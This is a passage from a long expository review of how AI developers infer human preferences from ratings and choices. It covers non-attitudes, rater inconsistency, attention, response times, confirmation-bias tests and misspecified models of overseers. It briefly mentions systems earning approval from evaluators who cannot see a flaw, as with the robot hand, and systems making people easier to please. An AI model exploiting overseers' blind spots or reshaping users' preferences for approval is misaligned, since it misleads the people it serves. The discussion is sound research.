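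Their main thought experiment takes place in a cafeteria, where Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is nearer the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but knows every relevant fact, never miscalculates and has perfect self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way of weighing health against enjoyment, in which case he can't work out which to pick by reasoning. If he then feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he makes no error by taking it. He could invent a fixed ranking of cake and fruit in order to be consistent, but that ranking would not have been a preference Joe already had.

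This argument concerns what could be true of Joe, and it doesn't show that most preferences are like his preference for cake. Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, customers who pay more have made a mistake, because prices, unlike mugs or cake, have an objective ranking.

Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version of purification, which they call *regularisation*. For example, a doctor treating an unconscious patient might have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. The doctor could turn these into a consistent set of preferences to make a decision, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. Infante and colleagues later conceded, in *On the Econ within* (2016), that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising.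 But Sugden (2021) still argued that most work in this area relies on an inner rational agent with no grounding in psychology.

### Ratings with no opinion behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. They are a more extreme problem than *constructed preferences*, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference may change with the context, but it does reflect something the person cares about.

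Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both are common in the data developers use for RLHF. They place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which contain no information about values, to genuine preferences. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases in which a person scored identical replies from the same chatbot at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and they sorted these cases into four types.

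| Type of response | Example | Share of cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 57% | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the reply | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | 9% | Fix the task or screen the raters |
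| Genuine but unsettled preference | Scores of 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 2% | Train on it |

These percentages don't show how common each type is overall, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The sorting was also a matter of judgement. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the reply. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. But some of these raters may have been comparing the greeting with other replies they had seen that day.

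The tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose are more useful than the percentages. A developer can show people the same item weeks apart, reword it, reverse the order of two answers, or compare ratings of different items that involve the same value. Large changes over time suggest non-attitudes, and large changes with wording suggest constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating about 5% of the items would add about 5% to the cost of collecting the data. These tests would not catch raters who consistently interpret the question differently from one another. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both could pass every test.

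### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers would train on. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each person with at least five ratings in a theme, the researchers calculated

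inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of their ratings.

Each random set had as many prompts as the theme. A ratio far below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means their ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general.

The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

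To see how this might affect training data, they simulated panels of five raters and recorded whether the majority rated each prompt above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their more detailed account, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. If the 18.6% includes both sets of changes, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

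The verdicts that remain after filtering may not be better. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions. One rater scores them 90, 90, 85, 95 and 90, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 95. The second rater may have read the prompts more carefully, but the filter would be more likely to remove their scores because they vary more. The 13-point gap could partly reflect a difference between people who condemn whole topics and people who judge each request separately.

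The ratios also give some support to the idea that people have real preferences. They were significantly below 1 on average, so most people's ratings had at least some structure. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Their results show that changing which raters a developer trusts can noticeably change the verdicts, and that collecting more ratings would not settle whom to trust.

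### Deliberation and the shaping of preferences

People who doubt that there is a hidden preference to recover have suggested other targets for AI systems. Christiano, who posed the easy goal inference problem, suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. He would rather define value through a process of deliberation, guided by what the person would say and do, than infer a hidden quantity from their behaviour. On this view, if a student thought carefully about the mug and settled on $5, it would be worth $5 to them because their deliberation led to that figure, whether or not they had it in mind beforehand.

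A difficulty is that deliberation can end in different places. Infante and colleagues discuss an example involving Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory. Savage considered two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and a chance at the larger prize in the second, which contradicted his own theory. He then imagined each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets. In both choices, 89 tickets pay the same whichever option he takes. The other 11 offer either $500,000 on every ticket or $2,500,000 on ten of them and nothing on the last. He decided to take the $500,000, changed his second choice to match, and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues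 see no reason to think that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. If Savage had considered the second choice first, he might have changed the first one instead.

A system that used deliberation would therefore need someone to choose the procedure, and that choice is another normative assumption.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus on how an AI system changes what people want. They describe preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and say that interacting with technology can change every layer. One of their examples is a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan over a weekend of YouTube recommendations. Giving a verdict can also change a preference, since people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong view before.

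Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a problem of control. A system's actions affect the world and the person's later preferences, and designers should regulate both effects. Changes in the person's values should be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in accurate beliefs and free of manipulation, and should leave the person better able to act when the future is uncertain.

This addresses the risk, mostly overlooked in the other approaches, that a system could earn approval by making people easier to please. But someone still has to judge which influences meet the criteria, because Kanwal and Tran accept that schools and public health campaigns may deliberately shape what people want. Requiring accurate beliefs also brings back the question of factual mistakes, since the designers need to know when a new preference rests on a false belief.

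### Correcting misunderstandings without an inner agent

The economist Douglas Bernheim (2016) accepts most of the case against hidden preferences but still thinks economists can identify mistakes. He calls "true preferences" fictions. At a given moment he may be worried about money, enjoying a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, but he has no overall sense of how well he is doing until he has to weigh these things together to make a choice or answer a question. The weights he gives them may depend on the context.

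He distinguishes *direct* judgements, about things people want for their own sake, from *indirect* judgements, about the means of getting them. In his example, Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but she misremembers and picks the yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. Her choice of box is an indirect judgement based on a false belief, while there is nothing wrong with her taste in fruit, which is a direct judgement.

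Bernheim calls a choice a mistake only if it meets two conditions:

1. The person misunderstands the options or their consequences, in a way that conflicts with the information available to them.
2. Without the misunderstanding, they would choose one of the other options.

The second condition matters because Norma might also prefer pears to apples, in which case she picked the right box for the wrong reason. Neither condition refers to true preferences, so they avoid the circular argument in which economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences and infer true preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. An observer can often check the first condition by asking Norma what she thinks is in the box, or by testing whether savers understand compound interest.

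Bernheim does not try to resolve inconsistencies that don't come from a misunderstanding. If someone values an object at $3 in one context and $5 in another, and understands the offer both times, Bernheim concludes that it is worth between $3 and $5 to them. More generally, he ranks one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. The mug experiment would also give a range, unless someone showed that the buyers or the sellers had misunderstood the offer.

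The drawback is that many questions have no answer. Infante and colleagues called an earlier version of this rule "rather unhelpful" because it ranks only the options on which a person's choices agree. A developer might also find it inconvenient, since a reward model normally gives each answer a single score. Suppose an overseer's score for an evasive answer varies between 54 and 87. The developer could rank it above an answer that always gets 40, but not above or below one that always gets 70. The overseer's ratings seem to support only this partial ranking.

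Bernheim's approach still needs a normative assumption about which details people care about. In another of his examples, Norman orders next week's lunch and picks a sandwich or a salad depending on how hungry he is when he orders. Bernheim would normally treat the time of ordering as irrelevant to Norman's wellbeing, but Norman could care about it. Similarly, a system has to make the modest assumption that the overseer who approved the wrong date for the bridge doesn't enjoy approving unchecked answers.

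His first condition also has to be loosened for many AI systems. The robot hand's evaluators had only one camera, so their belief that the hand was holding the ball may not have conflicted with any information available to them. But Bernheim's broader principle of deferring to indirect judgements only when they are correctly informed would also cover the evaluators.

### Correcting facts when the weights can move

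Factual correction can still work if preferences are partly constructed, but it will often give a range instead of a single number. In the code review example, the system lowered program A's score from +1 to −4 to account for a vulnerability that the reviewer had missed. Suppose the reviewer gives vulnerabilities a weight of −5 on days when they have just read about a cyberattack and −2 on other days. A's corrected score is then somewhere between −4 and −1.

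A safe, valid program is worth +1 on any day, so the system can still conclude that the reviewer would prefer it to A. But it could not rank A against a program that is always worth −2. Correction works best when the false belief matters more than any change in the weights. This is probably true of the robot hand, since few people who wanted a ball picked up would accept a hand that was only near the ball, whatever their mood.

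Some apparent instability may also come from factual mistakes. One rater in PluriHarms gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the two requests equivalent and treat the difference in ratings as a constructed preference that depends on wording. But the rater may not have realised that the second request was dangerous. A developer could apply Bernheim's test by asking what the rater thought each plan would do to the reactor.

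The rest of the data partly fits this explanation. On the reactor prompts, 24% of raters gave ratings that differed by more than 30 points, as did 22% on a pair about finding security flaws in software, but only 5% on a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. People may have been less consistent where they understood less. The comparison is imperfect, though, because most people rated the Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, which left little room for their ratings to differ.

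In other cases, the person has not misunderstood anything. People respond differently to a medical treatment when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equally accurate. A patient who has heard only the first may approve of the treatment, but might have refused it after hearing only the second. Neither verdict has to involve a false belief, so the patient may have two different informed verdicts on the same treatment.

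## Whether more or different data can replace assumptions

Developers usually collect verdicts *passively*, by showing people some outputs and recording their choices without investigating the reasons. They could also collect data *actively*, by changing what a person sees or experiences and observing how this affects their choices. Or they could record more than the choice, such as how long it took. The four views disagree about whether preferences and mistakes are hard to separate in all such data or only in passive verdicts.

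Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers a person's response to every possible experiment, so no experiment removes the need for a normative assumption. But a system that assumes something about how people choose may still need better data. Two papers from 2026 show that, even with such an assumption, passive verdicts can be insufficient to distinguish mistakes from preferences, and that other data can sometimes distinguish them.

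### Close calls and hidden differences

A reward model treats an even split between two answers as a sign that they are about equally good. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Wenqian Xing points out that an even split can occur either because the comparison is *hard because close*, where the answers really are about equally good, or because it is *hard because hidden*, where one answer is much better but the difference is difficult to notice.

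Xing's model is easiest to write in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds equal A's score minus B's score.

Xing adds attention to this, using an economic theory called *rational inattention*. Examining two answers takes effort, so people look only as closely as seems worthwhile. The reasoning goes as follows:

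1. Let κ (kappa) be the cost of finding out more about a particular pair. Someone who balances this cost against the benefit of choosing well will choose each answer with a probability proportional to d × exp(value/κ). Here d is how often they choose that answer in comparisons of this kind overall.
2. Dividing the probability for A by the probability for B and taking the logarithm gives log(d for A / d for B) + (value of A − value of B)/κ.
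3. Call the log odds ℓ, the first term η (eta), the difference in value Δ (delta), and 1/κ β (beta). Then

ℓ = η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference the person would see if they considered everything relevant, and β is the attention they pay. η is a default tendency, such as choosing the longer answer or the one that comes first. This formula follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions, so Xing adopts it as a simplified description of how people compare things.

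Suppose there is no default pull. If A is better by 0.2 and β is 1, the log odds of choosing A are 0.2, so people choose A 55% of the time. The result is the same if A is better by 2 but β is only 0.1. An ordinary reward model therefore gives A the same small lead in both cases. β was close to zero for the evaluators of the robot hand.

### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

Unequal attention can do worse than shrink the gaps. In one of Xing's examples, three items have real values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. They could be computer programs. B and C are nearly identical, so C's extra flaw stands out when a reviewer sees them side by side. A is laid out differently and is tedious to compare with either. The table adds specific numbers to Xing's example, on the assumption that reviewers compare each pair equally often.

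| Comparison | Real difference | Attention, β | Log odds | Share choosing the better program | Difference in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.07 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.33 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.27 |

The majority chooses the better program every time, yet the reward model scores B above A because the gaps between scores have to add up. If A beats B by 0.1 and B beats C by 0.5, then A should beat C by 0.6, but in the reviewers' choices that gap is only 0.1. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the reward model spreads the discrepancy of 0.5 evenly over them. This changes each gap by about 0.17, which is more than A's lead over B. If reviewers were equally attentive to every pair, the gaps would add up and only their scale would be wrong.

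A developer could avoid this particular error by ranking the programs by majority vote, but that works only if there is no default pull. Xing proves that without this assumption the votes are compatible with any values at all. Pick any values and any levels of attention, and set the default pull for each pair to

η = ℓ − β × (difference in the values you picked).

The formula then reproduces the votes exactly. In the example, C could be the best program, with a value of 2 against 0 for A. If β is 0.1, A still wins 52.5% of the votes with a default pull of 0.3 towards it. A developer who assumes there are no default pulls can tell from the majorities which program in each pair is better, but not by how much. This ambiguity resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but arises even though the model assumes that people lean towards the better option whenever they pay attention.

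With no default pull and a known level of attention, enough votes will eventually show which of two answers is better. Let δ be the size of the real difference and α the acceptable chance of picking the wrong answer. Xing proves that the number of votes must be at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²).

For a real difference of 1 and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 324 votes when β is 0.1 and about 1,300 when β is 0.05. Halving the attention β quadruples the number of votes needed, and at zero attention no number is enough. Helping people see a hidden difference is therefore more valuable than collecting more votes on it. OpenAI raised β for the robot hand's evaluators by adding white lines.

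### Evidence from chatbot votes and tilted bars

Xing looked for gaps that don't add up in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs of chatbots, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part that didn't add up accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. In simulations where a single list of scores was exactly right, random noise produced 2.5% on average, and fewer than one simulation in 100 reached 4.2%.

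So no single list of scores fully explains the votes, though the best list comes close. This is weak evidence about attention, because the votes come from many people asking about many things, and pooling them can produce the same pattern even if everyone pays full attention. The result also was not statistically significant when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each chatbot.

A second dataset shows attention more directly. In an earlier experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the real differences. Some participants were six times as sensitive to these differences as others. Participants took longer over harder comparisons, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

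A single choice provided only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time provided 0.035 bits. Identifying which of the four sizes it was could take up to 2 bits. The experimenters also tracked people's eyes. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with nearly as large a shift towards choosing it as one step of real difference. This looks like a default pull, although people may also look longer at a bar because they are already about to choose it.

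### What response times add

Much of the work on response times uses the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the total in favour of one option reaches a boundary, then chooses that option. Cautious people set the boundary further away. Someone with weak evidence and a distant boundary can choose the better option as often as someone with strong evidence and a nearby boundary, so we need response times to distinguish them. The cautious person takes longer.

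Data on response times can replace some assumptions about noise. In *Time will tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) found a condition on response times under which noisy choices reveal preferences, whatever the distribution of the noise. Standard models in economics and psychology satisfy this condition.

Response times can also help when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of a group choose A over B. Everyone may slightly prefer A, making the average preference for A 0.4, or half may strongly prefer A while the rest mildly prefer B, making it about 0.95. In the second case, the people who strongly prefer A should answer quickly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together identify the average preference of a mixed group of anonymous raters, while choices alone cannot. The proof assumes that choices follow the drift-diffusion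 model and that everyone is equally cautious.

Xing recommends using response times to tell close calls from hidden differences, but they seem poorly suited to this. Evaluators who can't see that the hand isn't touching the ball get no evidence of the difference, however long they look. In the drift-diffusion model, they should take as long over this pair as over two equally good clips. Slow, evenly split answers suggest that the evaluators were trying, but don't show whether the clips differed. An evaluator who is confidently wrong may also answer quickly. The experiment with the bars doesn't test either problem, because the difference was always visible.

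Real response times are also messy. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes them as essentially free to collect, and collecting them doesn't disturb the user. But in *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) got no benefit from them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. They had allowed for differences in speed between workers by comparing each worker's times only with that worker's other times. One possible reason is that the workers also had to rate and justify their choices, so the recorded times included more than the time spent choosing.

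Kaufmann and colleagues gave more weight to pairs on which the four people judging them agreed, which raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Asking each person whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. However, weighting by agreement does not correct mistakes that the judges share.

In earlier work, other researchers used clicks or time spent to decide how much to trust each verdict. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), they did not test whether these adjustments reduce bias.

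### The same choices in a different world

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider an observer who sees what a user chooses but not how well the choices turn out. The user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability μ (mu), and learns from experience which ones work. But the user has a fixed bias in how they perceive the results. They recognise a success with probability u and mistake a failure for a success with probability v. An option therefore seems to succeed with probability

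ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose a coding tool works 60% of the time, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15. Then ν (nu) is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.51. The biased user treats this tool as an unbiased user would treat one that works 51% of the time. Both users are equally likely to record a success, so they form the same beliefs with the same probabilities and are equally likely to make any given choice next. The same holds for every later choice and for the other tools. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method using only the users' choices can tell the two apart better than chance. In their simulations, trained classifiers were right 50% of the time, even after 800 choices.

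A fixed bias can reverse the user's ranking. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, a tool that works 60% of the time seems to work 50% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time seems to work 70%. An observer who took the user's choices at face value would recommend the worse tool.

The proof assumes that the observer doesn't see the results. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the options' actual results could tell the two users apart. So passive data may be enough when someone can check the facts, for example by running the code and finding that it works 60% of the time. This supports the view that factual mistakes are a special case. Checking doesn't help when success means that the user enjoyed a conversation, because there is no separate record of how much they should have enjoyed it.

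### Exposing a bias with planned failures

Active data can reveal *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes, so they can keep choosing a worse option. In one set of 4,000 simulations, 1,824 users got stuck on an option that worked only half the time, although a better one was available.

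The observer can identify a strong confirmation bias by making an option that the user trusts fail many times in a row, then checking whether the user chooses it again. An unbiased user soon thinks less of the option and switches, while a user with a strong confirmation bias interprets most of the failures as successes, grows more confident and stays.

The observer can either force users to keep trying the option or let them choose freely and make it fail whenever they pick it. In the main simulations, the forced version reached 95% accuracy after about 16 rounds and the free version after 27. Unbiased users had fewer planned failures in the free version, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1, because they could stop choosing the option. With a weaker bias, the forced version needed about 24 rounds, and the free version didn't reach 95% within 600. These results come from an ideal observer that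 has a correct model of how both kinds of user behave. When Biechy and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as the observer, its accuracy levelled off at 68% with forced choices and 55% with free ones.

Planned failures may not reveal a fixed bias. Suppose a user overlooks a quarter of successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, so that u is 0.75 and v is 0. This user sees every planned failure as a failure, as an unbiased user would, so the two users' choices remain indistinguishable. Planned successes might reveal the bias, because this user would still see a quarter of them as failures, but Biechy and colleagues analyse only planned failures. If v is above zero, planned failures affect the two users differently, but nobody has worked out how reliably an observer could tell them apart.

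It is also unknown whether passive observation could identify confirmation bias. The proof that choices reveal nothing applies to a fixed bias, and a bias that grows with the user's confidence might leave a recognisable pattern. Observing many people who use the same options might also help, by showing how well the options really work. Biechy and colleagues suggest that an observer could then classify most users passively and run tests only on the doubtful cases.

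Even a successful test relies on the model's normative assumption that users want whatever works. Someone who likes a chatbot's friendly manner and doesn't much mind its errors would also keep using it after repeated failures. The test would label this person biased, and a system that acted on the result would override a real preference.

### What intervening costs the person

Biechy and colleagues don't recommend running their test on real users. They say 16 failures in a row would frustrate people, damage their trust and drive some of them away. They also think fabricating results should be prohibited, and would allow tests only in low-stakes settings, with consent and with real evidence against the user's belief. But consent makes the test harder to interpret, because people who know that some failures are staged have good reason to ignore them, and the test counts ignoring failures as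 bias.

A gentler intervention is to change how people express their preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested with human participants whether this could bring their answers closer to the preference model the developer assumes. This replaces an assumption about how people naturally judge with one about how they judge after being influenced. The second assumption may be easier to make true, but someone has to make sure the influence changes only how people report their preferences, not what they want.

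A developer can also change the situation in which people choose. Suppose someone walks to work through a park every day, either because they like the park or because it is the quickest route. If the path is closed at the far end and they still go to the park, they probably like it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. But the method requires knowing what the person believes about each environment, and usually assumes that those beliefs are true. This assumption fails if the walker hasn't heard about the closure and enters the park only because they think it is the quickest route.

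### Asking people what they believe

The most direct way to learn what someone believes is to ask. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that economists should do this more often, because the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Since the early 1990s, surveys have increasingly asked people for the probabilities of events in their own lives.

In the code review example, a developer could ask the reviewer how likely program A is to have a vulnerability. If the reviewer approves the program, an answer of 5% suggests that they missed the vulnerability, while 95% suggests that they don't mind it. A security scanner cannot provide this evidence about what the reviewer believes. Answering takes the reviewer little time, and the developer can compare the stated probabilities with how often vulnerabilities turn up across many programs.

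Asking reviewers to state their beliefs assumes that they know those beliefs and report them honestly. The question can also change what a reviewer believes, because someone asked to estimate the chance of a vulnerability will probably start looking for one. That may improve the new verdict, but it makes the stated belief a poor guide to verdicts the reviewer gave without being asked. The developer can also only ask about flaws they have thought of. Tasks with known goals avoid the need for honest reports, though people may judge differently on other tasks.

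Developers can also try to observe the reasoning behind a verdict. A reviewer who thinks aloud may mention the vulnerability and dismiss it, which is good evidence that they saw it. Silence is harder to interpret, and a reason given afterwards may not be the one that led to the verdict. Eye tracking is more intrusive but doesn't depend on what the reviewer says. It can show that a reviewer never looked at the vulnerable line, and so can't have spotted the flaw there and decided that it didn't matter, but a reviewer who did look may still have missed the flaw.

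## How accurate a model of the overseer has to be

Stated beliefs, eye tracking and response times only partly reveal what an overseer was thinking, so any model built from them will be wrong somewhere. A model whose assumptions are wrong is *misspecified*, and more data may not bring it closer to the truth. Developers can improve their models a little at a time and expect better results if a roughly right model still gives a roughly right preference, but if a small error can reverse the inferred preference, only a perfect model is safe.

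### Wrong about actions, plans or information

In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe three things a system can get wrong about a person: what they could do, what they were planning and what they knew.

If a system's model of a person includes an action the person couldn't take, the system may infer that they wanted to avoid it. For example, if an app has no thumbs-down button but the model includes one, the app's users will seem to have no complaints.

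Long-term plans are a problem because a bad model of them can still predict behaviour very well. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the plan could reach 100%, but a minor error about the details might bring it below 99%. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last. After six days, a model that assumes random slips assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, while a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never does.

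The case closest to a factual mistake is a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. To illustrate how strong this inference can be with invented numbers, suppose the system initially assigns equal probability to coffee and a walk as the person's goal. Someone who wants a walk goes towards the closed café half the time. Someone who wants coffee goes there 95% of the time if they don't know it is closed, but 5% of the time if they do, because another café is open in the other direction.

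| What the system assumes | Chance of this route if they want coffee | Inferred chance that they wanted coffee |
|---|---|---|
| They knew the café was closed | 5% | 9% |
| There was a 20% chance they didn't know | 23% | 32% |
| They didn't know | 95% | 66% |

A person who wanted coffee but didn't know the café was closed looks like someone who probably didn't want it. After three such walks to different closed cafés, the first system would put the chance that they like coffee at 0.1%, and the second at 9%. Allowing for some ignorance keeps the second system from becoming almost certain of the wrong answer, though it still doesn't reach the right one.

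### Whether small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

The discouraging result relies on a contrived person. In Hong and colleagues' example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a single unknown quantity θ (theta) determines whether they like low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The system assumes that they choose noisily but sensibly. The real person does, except that if they like low numbers, they also greatly overvalue a tiny range of numbers next to 1. This range can be so narrow that they almost never pick from it, so the system's model of them is nearly perfect. But if the only choice the system observes is a 1, it infers that θ is about 1 when it is really about 0. Hong and colleagues proved that such a person exists for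 any task with a continuous range of actions, any set of observations and any model error, however small. They don't expect to meet this person in practice, because the oddity has to fall on exactly the choices that the system happened to observe.

The encouraging result is a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D.

D measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations they encounter. The constant c measures how sharply the choices distinguish one value of θ from another. If c is 2 and D is 0.01, the typical error in θ is at most about 0.1.

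The limit holds only if the choice probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, this means that once an action starts becoming less likely as θ increases, it can't become more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple maze can violate this condition. In their maze, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

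They also showed that D is at most a fixed multiple of the person's error about how the world works. With the settings of their maze experiments, however, that multiple is about 75,000, so the bound is too loose to guarantee much and the argument depends mostly on the experiments.

In those experiments, a simulated person moved around three small grids where 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. A distant goal beyond some lava was worth 3, and a nearer stopping place was worth 1. The person underestimated the chance of a wrong move, but the system assumed they knew the true chance. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew smoothly with D, but less than proportionally. The same happened when the simulated person was short-sighted, and in *Lunar Lander*, where the system had to infer where the player wanted to land.

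Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 real people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained a program to imitate them. They blended this program with a near-perfect player in different proportions and used each blend as the system's model of the humans. The inferred landing place became more accurate as the blend became more human, with no sudden jumps. This is reassuring, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer. Making the blend more human also brought the whole model closer to how people played, while a designer who fixes one bias in a model usually leaves others in place.

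### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. If an action is worth 0.01 and the system infers −0.01, the error is small, but the system would advise against an action it should recommend. Skalse and Abate instead compare reward functions by how they rank policies, on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1 (the reverse ranking), with about 0.5 meaning the two are unrelated.

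An earlier paper, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors three standard models of a person tolerate.

| Model of the person | Errors tolerated if only the best policy has to come out right | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking has to |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | None | None |
| Takes better actions more often (*Boltzmann rationality*, which applies the idea behind the Bradley–Terry formula to sequences of actions) | Any, if the person takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | A wrong estimate of how noisy the person is |
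| Balances reward against keeping their actions random (*maximum causal entropy*) | Some, with no simple description | A wrong estimate of how much they favour randomness |

None of the three is robust to a wrong assumption about what the person believes their actions will do, or about how heavily they discount the future. The 2024 paper proved that even a tiny error of either kind can produce a distance of 0.5 or more. In one of its examples, pressing "right" on a slippery floor moves a walker straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability, while on a solid floor it always moves them straight right. Suppose the walker dislikes moving straight right, at −1, and enjoys each diagonal, at +2 (these values are invented). If they wrongly believe the floor is slippery, pressing "right" is worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 to them, so they press it. A system that assumes they know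 the floor is solid infers that they like moving straight right, when they actually dislike it.

A smaller error does the same damage only if the person's preferences are stranger. If the walker thinks there is only a 1% chance of slipping, each diagonal must be worth 199 to make up for the −1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one bizarre reward function is enough for a model to fail. They suggest that ruling out such functions in advance might restore the guarantee, as long as the designer doesn't rule out the true one. Ruling them out is another normative assumption, but a fairly mild one in cases like this.

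The two pairs of results are compatible, because small errors in the model can be disastrous for people with very unusual preferences but are probably manageable for most others. This is only modestly reassuring for anyone interpreting approvals, since an overseer's factual mistake is often large. The evaluators who thought the robot was holding the ball were wrong about the one fact that mattered, and a system that assumed they could see the gap between the robot and the ball would be making a large error.

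### People who choose in order to teach

An overseer who knows that a system is learning from them may choose their verdicts to teach it. For example, a user might give a thumbs-down to an answer they quite liked because they want shorter answers in future. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compared the two ways a system can be wrong about whether a person is teaching it like this.

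Suppose a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a *literal* person, who is just going somewhere, walks on the grass half the time, while a *pedagogic* person always does, to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees the person keep to the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it still gives a one in three chance that grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it concludes that grass is forbidden. Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one therefore makes the robot's conclusion too weak, and the opposite mistake makes it too strong.

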